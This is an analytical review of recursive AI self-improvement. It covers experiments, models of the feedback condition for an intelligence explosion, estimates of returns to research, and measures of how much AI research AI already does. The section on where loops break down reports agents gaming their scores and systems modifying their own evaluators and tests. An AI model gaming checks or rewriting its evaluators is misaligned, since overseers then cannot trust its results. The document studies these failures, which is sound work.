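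The mixed result came from STOP, an early system that rewrites a program for improving code. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the positive results. It describes a system that can change its training data, scaffold and weights, as well as its methods for choosing those changes. The researchers had the original improver and the updated improver each work on a copy of the same system. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, nearly 50% more. An intelligence explosion would require results of this kind, but this one comes from a preprint by the system's own developers and covers a single step. To show compounding, they would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage grows.

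Other studies, including the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, made a weaker comparison between a loop that can change its improver and one that can't. If the first loop does better, that shows that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But the two loops soon contain different systems, so the result doesn't show that a later improver would beat an earlier one from the same starting point.

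Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE² directly by having the agent from step 47 of the main run drive the outer loop for 50 steps, three times, starting from a copy of itself. The engineers' agent also did three 50-step runs, starting from the same step-47 agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the engineers' agent after about 40, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to conclude anything and say that more would be prohibitively expensive.

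Both averages are also close to the 0.778 that the original run reached. Perhaps the tasks or the fixed language model set a limit near there, in which case the final grades would be similar even if one agent were the better improver. The number of steps would then be the more useful measure. If one agent really needed only half as many steps, that would matter a great deal, so the step comparison is the part of the experiment most worth repeating.

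*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, similarly concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. But existing studies haven't shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates. Even passing a series of swap tests wouldn't show whether the gains grow faster than the remaining problems get harder, which is the condition for runaway growth.

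### Where the loops break down

Many later systems have had problems similar to EURISKO's credit-stealing heuristic. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model judged its own answers and approved more and more of them while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In a robotics study they cite, one change after another passed its tests, but the robot never managed the task. The usual defence is to score versions on data they can't see. This may have helped in AIDE², where agents gamed the score on a separate set of tasks in 55% of cases at the start and 32% at the end. That is an improvement, but 32% is still high for an agent that is supposed to judge its own successors.

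A self-modifying program can overfit without cheating, because a loop that tries hundreds of changes on the same tasks will find some that suit only those tasks. *RecurSciBench* (2026) ran four self-improving systems on scientific research and then tested 24 of the resulting versions on 20 new tasks. Half of the versions did worse overall than the agents they started from, and every version got worse on at least eight tasks. But one of the four systems improved overall every time and another declined every time, so the design of the loop evidently matters.

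Two methods have made some progress against this problem. RRSI limits how much each proposal may change and discards changes that look tailored to the test. 虎嗅网 reports gains of up to 4.3 points over a loop without these restrictions, measured on benchmarks outside the loop. REUSE requires stronger evidence before it accepts a change. In its developers' experiments, other acceptance rules wrongly accepted up to 20.7% of changes, while REUSE wrongly accepted none.

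Stronger evidence costs money, and testing already takes up most of the budget. 虎嗅网 cites research that puts verification at 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. At those rates, an AI that produced proposals at no cost would cut the total by only 6% to 25%. To save more, it would also have to spend less on testing, either by making fewer bad proposals or by predicting which ones will fail. ELITE, a method from November 2026, skips the task tests inside the loop and has a model combine the best mechanisms from several versions of the code. It reached 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, almost level with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in roughly a ninth of the time. Tests are still needed at the end to check whether the combined version works.

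Some fields have no quick, easy way to test results. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields and found that 53 relied on automatic checks, simulations or reproducing a known result. None of the 33 loops they added in August 2026 depended on laboratory work or expert judgement. AI research is easier to test than work in most fields, except for the choice of research directions.

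A loop is also limited if its language model stays fixed, as it did in AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine. A better scaffold can help a model use its abilities more fully, but presumably only up to a point. However, AI companies replace their models every few months, so a loop that edits scaffolds can start again with each new model, and a loop like AlphaEvolve's can help train that model. Self-Rewriting suggests that a model may also be able to change its own weights between releases, though so far only in small ways.

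People also set the goal in all of these systems. This need not prevent an explosion, because "do AI research more cheaply" is broad enough for a loop to work on for a long time. A fixed benchmark is narrower, and once a system has nearly mastered it, the scores stop showing which changes help. The system could write harder tests as it improves, but it could also make them easier or make them reward the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues found 14 studies in which the system changed its own evaluator, scoring guidelines or tests, and eight of those reported no fixed outside standard to check the changes against. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system whose evaluators change along with its agents, accepts a new evaluator only after comparing that evaluator's verdicts with a fixed set of objective or human labels.

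## When self-improvement accelerates: the feedback condition

Every improvement to AI software gives researchers, human or artificial, a better tool for finding the next one. But the next one is also usually harder to find, because the easy ideas tend to be found first. Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger. Most recent work on this question starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general.

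### The research equation

Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that when $A$ doubles, the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let $R$ be research effort. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and $k$ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. People working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so with $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $kA^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling of $A$ cuts this rate by 29% if effort stays the same.

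When people do the research, companies can raise $R$ by hiring more of them. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many artificial researchers, so $R$ is proportional to $A$. With the number of chips absorbed into $k$, the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This rises with $A$ only if $\lambda > \beta$, that is, if $r = \lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. The ratio $r$, called the returns to research, is how many times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When $r$ is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles software efficiency, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. Ord uses $r$ for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$, but his threshold is the same.

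In this derivation, the artificial researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on increasing their intelligence.

### Two worked cases

Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so it multiplies the time that the next doubling takes by $2^{\beta-\lambda}$. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and $\beta$ is 0.5:

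| | $\lambda = 0.6$, so $r = 1.2$ | $\lambda = 0.4$, so $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.933 | 1.072 |
| First ten doublings | 90 months | 167 months |
| Next ten | 45 months | 334 months |
| Ten after that | 22 months | 669 months |
| All further doublings | 22 months | no limit |

In the first case, the times form a geometric series that adds up to 12/(1 − 0.933), or about 179 months, so in the model software becomes infinitely efficient after just under 15 years. In the second case it never does, although it still improves a thousandfold in the first 14 years.

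The two cases look similar at first. The second doubling takes 11.2 months in one and 12.9 months in the other, a difference that noise in real measurements could easily hide.

Software won't become infinitely efficient, and Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field believes it will. By the time a doubling took one day, software would have to be more than 10<sup>25</sup> times as efficient as at the start. Particular kinds of software reach their limits much sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the kernels that run on AI chips. If a kernel already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

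Ord adds a limit that would apply even if software could improve forever. Each round of self-improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If a round takes at least three months, ten years allow at most 40 rounds, and 40 finite gains can't add up to an infinite one. Rounds may become much shorter, since some self-modifying programs in recent experiments change themselves without a training run, but each round will still take some time.

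Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose successive doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the $n$th taking $12/n$ months. The times shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit. Ord's example, $dA/dt = A\log A$, behaves in much this way. The standard equation excludes such cases because it assumes that the rate of improvement is a power of $A$, an assumption that is convenient but has no special justification.

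Ord published this argument in August 2026. It contains no estimate of how strong the loop is, so later measurements can't overturn it. However, it also contains no estimate of how short a round could become. If rounds shrank to a few days, software might improve enormously before the limit made any difference.

### One-off speed-ups and growing ones

A new tool that makes every researcher twice as productive raises the growth rate once, by increasing $k$ in the equation without changing the exponents. If doublings had been taking 12 months, each might now take 6, provided that hiring keeps up with the growing difficulty of the work. With the feedback from the first worked case, successive doublings would take 6 months, then 5.6, then 5.2. We would need to observe several more doublings to tell which pattern Anthropic's recent speed-up follows.

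Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, therefore distinguishes between the initial speed-up from automating AI research, the value of $r$ (which determines whether progress then accelerates), and the distance to the limits of software. A feedback loop with a low $r$ can still be more disruptive for years than one with a higher $r$. Suppose automation triples the pace overnight, so that the first doubling takes 4 months, but $r$ is 0.8. The pace then falls, taking 16 doublings and more than nine years to return to its original level. With $r$ at 1.2 and no initial speed-up, software doubles about twice in the first two years, compared with about five times in the other case, and is still behind after those nine years.

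### Work that still needs people and chips

Besides AI labour, the only input considered so far, research needs compute for experiments, such as trial runs of a new training method. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Even a million AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for compute.

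How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If $N$ is research labour and $E$ is compute for experiments, and both carry equal weight, a common formula for total effort is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}N^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. Suppose labour grows while compute for experiments stays the same:

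| $\sigma$ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If $\sigma$ is below 1, extra labour can raise effort only up to a limit, and the loop eventually fades however high $r$ is. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, effort grows only with the square root of labour, so $r$ would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. If $\sigma$ is above 1, labour eventually accounts for most of the effort, and the threshold for $r$ returns to 1.

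Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets relatively cheaper. Their estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution, depending on how they set up the model. One unsettled question is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient training lets the same chips run more small experiments, but this eases the bottleneck only if those experiments are informative enough to replace ones near full size.

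Training compute may also be a bottleneck. In tests of older model designs, changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for nearly all of a roughly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Other changes accounted for only a 2.6-fold gain. Future scale-dependent ideas might do little for a company that can't enlarge its training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have looked for ideas that suit large models because they expected models to get larger. With fixed hardware, they might look for other kinds of ideas.

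The remaining human work is a third bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research as a large set of tasks, a share $\alpha$ of which AI can do. If the tasks can't easily replace one another, the ones left to people hold back the whole. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can't exceed

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

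times what the people could do alone. Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity between tasks. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 times if $\sigma$ is 0, and about 370 times at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61. So partial automation could allow a very large one-off speed-up, but further acceleration requires the human share to keep shrinking.

Hardware won't stay fixed, because better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that individual AI companies already benefit from this. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds feedback from designing better chips and building chip factories. A loop too weak to sustain itself through software alone might do so with these kinds of feedback included. It would run more slowly, because a factory takes longer to build than a program takes to write.

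### Estimates of r

While people do nearly all the research, one can estimate $r$ from two growth rates. Software grows at a steady rate only if growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty, that is, if $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, where $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. So

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year while the number of researchers grows 2.4-fold. Then $r$ is ln 3/ln 2.4, or 1.25. Researchers have applied variants of this method to several kinds of software. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI used computer chess in 2024, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates with Epoch in 2025, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson surveyed several fields the same year. Tadepalli collects the results alongside a new estimate:

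| Source | Software | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Language models and computer vision | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

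Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the choice of data can move an estimate across that threshold. In the example above, measuring research effort by the supply of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year, would lower $r$ from 1.25 to 0.92. The choice of software measure matters even more. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth. One, based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, would by itself give an $r$ of about 1.4. Another, which counts only gains that don't depend on scale, would give about 0.1.

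All these estimates also come from periods when compute was growing quickly and people did the research. If some of the progress came from larger experiments rather than more researchers, $r$ would be lower on fixed hardware. Nobody has yet measured whether artificial researchers duplicate each other's work more than people do.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

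$$r \times (\text{research effort gained per ECI point}) \times (\text{ECI points gained from better software}) > 1$$

Growth in research effort and in software efficiency is measured on a logarithmic scale. The value of $r$ is 1, on the rough assumption that both triple every year. The third quantity, the number of ECI points a model gains when compute or software efficiency grows 2.7-fold, is about 6.5. So for the loop to sustain itself, one more ECI point must raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

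For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a product of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

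Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites the same model, in which the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger given the fourfold figure. Much of the difference between these estimates could come from assumptions about uplift (how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it). In the model, the loop is five to ten times too weak if research effort is multiplied by only 1.3 to 1.6 in total over the 16 points.

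Naam's estimate is defensible, though it depends on how much weight labour carries in research, which nobody outside the companies knows. The estimate sounds low given Thomas Kwa's argument in July, reported in METR's *Notes*, that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. But that gain applies only to labour, and research also needs chips. If labour carries half the weight and $\sigma$ is 1, doubling its productivity raises total effort only 1.4 times, which would leave the loop about seven times too weak.

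The conclusion that the loop is too weak is less secure than either calculation suggests. Two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" in a July note, METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and said that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. There are two specific reasons for doubt:

- The value of $r$ may be wrong. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, $r$ is about 2.1, the requirement falls to about 7% a point, and the loop passes. But effort has probably also grown faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.
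- An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If research effort doubled over the last four of those points, the recent gain was about 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

Newer figures make the second reason more pressing. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model now say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled, the loop would meet the feedback condition as long as the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. But people's reports of their own productivity are unreliable, and a twelvefold gain at one's own tasks may mean a much smaller gain in research.

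These figures come from METR's November report on Anthropic, which postdates both the latest version of the economists' paper (15 September) and Naam's essay (27 September). One of Naam's reasons, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report has since contradicted this, but his other arguments, such as diminishing returns, don't depend on it. The same article describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That is probably right, but it only means that $\beta$ is above zero. Both worked cases had a $\beta$ of 0.5, and one of them accelerated.

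### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October, uses historical trends instead of uplift and finds the question much more open. It sets two conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. The compute needed to run AI has to fall fast enough, because that lets more artificial researchers run on the same chips. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Neither can make up for the other. Many AI systems that each need little compute would still be held up by the tasks they can't do, while a very capable AI that needs a lot of compute would have to spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks.

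Each condition has its own version of $r$, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table above. The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. Those ranges only reflect how far the published figures disagree, so, as Tadepalli points out, the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

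The capability estimate rests on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and takes the spread of task lengths from 96 METR tasks. On these assumptions, every doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work. Real research probably contains more long projects than METR's suite, and it includes choices of direction that may be hard for reasons other than length. At the lowest value in Tadepalli's range for how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, each doubling automates only 30% of what remains, but the capability return is still about 1.4. So the condition can hold even if the estimated spread of task lengths is quite inaccurate. It would fail if models could never do some tasks, however long the horizon became.

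The efficiency condition is more doubtful. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. The estimate also compares a fall in running costs from April 2024 to November 2025 with growth in staff since late 2022, and it counts only people as research effort. The model's largest omission is compute for experiments, and including it could only make an explosion harder. On the other hand, if AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat this only as a gain in efficiency at that task.

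Even if $r$ were exactly 1.07, it wouldn't mean a sudden explosion. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, each doubling is only 2.4% shorter than the last, and the model takes about 42 years to diverge. Over a decade, it makes little difference whether $r$ is slightly above or below 1, and the size of the initial speed-up matters more.

### What an observer would have to measure

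Better data on a few quantities would narrow these disagreements considerably:

- How fast software efficiency is growing. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than all the other inputs together. Outsiders also lack reliable figures for the training compute of models since 2024. Measurements at several model sizes would show how much of the progress depends on scale.
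- How fast research effort is growing. This requires the growth in research staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, as well as the share of spending on each. The shares are informative because a company that spends its budget well puts 20% of it into an input only if 1% more of that input raises research effort by about 0.2%. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what companies spend on running AI for their own research.
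- How much research effort a better model adds. A company could give comparable teams different generations of a model at random and compare how much research they complete, instead of asking them how productive they feel.
- How long a round takes, from finding an improvement to using the improved system for research.
- How well labour can replace compute for experiments. Randomly varying how much of each a team gets would be the best test, but an expensive one.

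As a cheaper substitute for that last experiment, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Doubling is probably too small a change to be informative. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and equal weights, twice the researchers would speed up progress 1.19 times if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 1.25 times if it is 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. With ten times the researchers, the speedups would be 1.4 and 2.4 times, which a manager might be able to tell apart.

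## How much AI research is already done by AI

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does that can seem contradictory because they measure different things. Some give the share of output, usually code, that AI produces. Others give the share of work that AI leads while people supervise. Others give the uplift, which compares what researchers get done with and without AI.

Suppose a project used to take a researcher ten days: three writing code, two monitoring training runs, and five reading, planning and interpreting results. An agent now writes 90% of the code, which cuts the researcher's coding time to half a day. It also monitors the runs by itself, so it leads 20% of the work. The other five days haven't changed, so the project still takes five and a half days, an uplift of only 1.8.

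Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks don't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern and proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people.

### AI-written code

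In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and by April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. Google now says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code (Chan et al.). At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, since much of Google's code has nothing to do with AI research.

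AI can write 80% of the code without having taken over 80% of what programmers used to do. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, according to a July note by Thomas Kwa that METR published. If AI writes 80% of that code, people write the other 20%, which is still 1.6 times as much as they wrote before. The AI share is above 80%, so the human part may be smaller. But AI could have added most of its code on top of what people would have written anyway. The extra code is probably worth less per line, because people used to write only what seemed worth the effort.

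OpenAI's figures for agent activity are even harder to translate into research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that output for the typical research employee had grown 124-fold since December 2025, which does not mean that research went 124 times faster. By mid-August 2026 the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, so by hours alone AI did about three-quarters of the work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by October each researcher's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day. But an agent's hours are not equivalent to a person's, because an agent can spend an hour on a dead end that a person would have avoided, or finish in five minutes something that would take a person all day.

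Some of the code that AI writes is also bad. In March 2026 METR reported that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Those agents worked without human feedback, so the result probably overstates the problem in a company where engineers correct the code as they go. But correcting code takes time, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

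### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to measure how much of the work AI does, not just how much output it produces. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives definitions of the main ones, and the shares for August follow from Anthropic's totals:

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
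|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds the problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or gives more limited help | Under 10% |

In February the share at AL4 was below 1%.

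IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. Separate Claude models assigned the levels.

Anthropic uses its own models to assess how much of the work its models do. Separate graders are sensible, but they could make the same errors as the investigator. Written records may also overstate AI's share, because an agent logs everything it does, while two people may work out the important part of a task over lunch and leave no record. The company could check for this by having outsiders interview the people involved in a random sample of tasks and assign the levels themselves.

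Even if the ratings are right, the rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change. For example, if completing "most" of a task means more than half, and agents could do 45% of many tasks in February and 55% in August, a modest improvement would have moved all of those tasks past the threshold. The index also doesn't directly measure how much each task matters, so AI could lead a quarter of the work by doing only the routine tasks.

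Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches it in early 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first.

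### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher days. Under this definition, people choose the questions and can help along the way. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

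OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, and every type had grown since January. Writing code was already the largest, and technical help and monitoring of training runs also rose notably. High-level planning remained a very small share. Attendance fell at the regular sessions several teams held to help researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is better evidence of useful work than a count of lines, because researchers could get help from people and used it less.

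The most disputed part of the September report is a chart of how often agents succeeded at real research tasks between January and July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It concluded that success rates had generally risen. Naam interpreted the same data as showing no change in the length of task the agents could handle.

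A flat success rate could hide real progress if researchers gave the agents harder tasks as they improved. Suppose that in January researchers delegated only easy three-hour tasks, and the agents completed half of them. If by July researchers delegated equal numbers of easy and hard three-hour tasks, and the agents completed 70% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, the success rate would still be 50%. The success rate can also overstate progress if researchers learn which tasks suit an agent and keep the rest for themselves. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned in November that changes in what its researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement it measured.

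The November figures, which run to October, make it hard to maintain that there has been no growth. Agents' rate of success without help on two-to-four-hour tasks roughly doubled from March, to 46%, and rose even faster on longer tasks. Naam now describes the growth as slow instead of absent. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

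Agents succeed at 80% of 16-minute tasks and about 46% of three-hour tasks, which are eleven times as long. So length can't be the main reason that agents fail at short tasks. Unclear instructions and unfamiliar kinds of work probably matter more. If so, a single time horizon, such as 16 minutes, is a poor summary of what the agents can do.

### Developer trials and other measures of uplift

The best way to measure uplift is to randomize the use of AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

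The slowdown no longer holds, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer data suggest a material speed-up from more recent models. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant because much of the evidence on uplift is self-reported. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would only reduce a self-reported twelvefold uplift, like those in METR's November report on Anthropic, to eightfold, but nobody knows whether the error is still that large.

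In the follow-up study, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others took part but held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 80% of the time on five of them and 10% on the others. The true saving is 45%, but if the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the one it measured.

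Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer might have four tasks that would each take two hours by hand. If four agents do them in parallel and each task takes three hours, every task looks 50% slower, but the developer finishes eight hours' work in three. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running 16 or more.

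METR therefore considers this kind of trial unreliable and has tried other methods. In February 2026 Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find an upper limit on the productivity gain. Adding up how long the agents' work would have taken by hand overstates the gain, because people give agents many tasks they would never have done themselves.

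Kwa's estimate that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive starts from the eightfold rise in merged code and relies on standard economic assumptions. A simple model shows how such an inference can work. Suppose research output depends on code and other work, and that code can partly replace the other work, as when a researcher tests ten variants instead of thinking hard about which one to try. If code has a weight of $s$ in this mix, and researchers do as much of the other work as before, eight times the code multiplies output by

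$$8^{s}$$

The uplift is exactly 2 with a weight of one-third, 2.8 with a weight of one-half, and only 1.2 with a weight of one-tenth. The model also treats the code as equally good, so the uplift is lower if agents need more lines to do the same job.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. A team that is indifferent between losing 40% of its people and losing its agents values 60 people with agents as much as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7 in labour. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. These answers are opinions, and nobody had to make the trade, but weighing agents against colleagues is probably easier than guessing how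 productive one would be without AI.

### Amdahl's law and the remaining human work

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

Take a project that needs 100 hours of work, 80 of which AI can make ten times faster. Those 80 hours become 8, the other 20 stay as they are, and the project takes 28 hours. It goes about 3.6 times faster, not ten times. Changing one thing at a time shows what would help further:

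| Change | Hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 3.6 times |
| AI's part is 100 times faster instead of ten | 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| AI's part takes no time at all | 20 | 5 times |
| AI takes over half of the human part, at ten times the speed | 19 | 5.3 times |
| People spend 8 hours checking AI's work | 36 | 2.8 times |

Taking over another ten hours of human work saves more time than making AI infinitely fast at what it already does. As AI improves, the human steps also take up a larger share of the time, rising from 20% before to 71% in the 28-hour version. This is why researchers can feel busier with planning and checking even as AI does more of the work.

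The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. OpenAI similarly expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says compute may hold research back more as other bottlenecks ease.

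The law can also give an estimate of uplift from Anthropic's index, if the shares in the index are shares of working time. Suppose AI makes the work it leads ten times faster and the work it collaborates on twice as fast. Work that took 100 hours would then take 44.6 (2.6 led by AI, 32 collaborative and 10 unchanged), an overall speed-up of 2.2. If only the led work got faster, the speed-up would be 1.3, and if only the collaborative work did, it would be 1.5. The two speeds are guesses, but they show that close collaboration could add more to uplift than the 26% of work that AI leads. This fits Anthropic's statement to METR that research had sped up mainly because AI assisted people, and much less because it worked fully autonomously.

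Amdahl's law may understate the gain from faster coding because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which they don't. If coding took a third of their time and became eight times faster with the mix unchanged, they would finish projects 1.4 times as fast and write only 1.4 times as much code. Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold, which suggests that people now use code much more freely.

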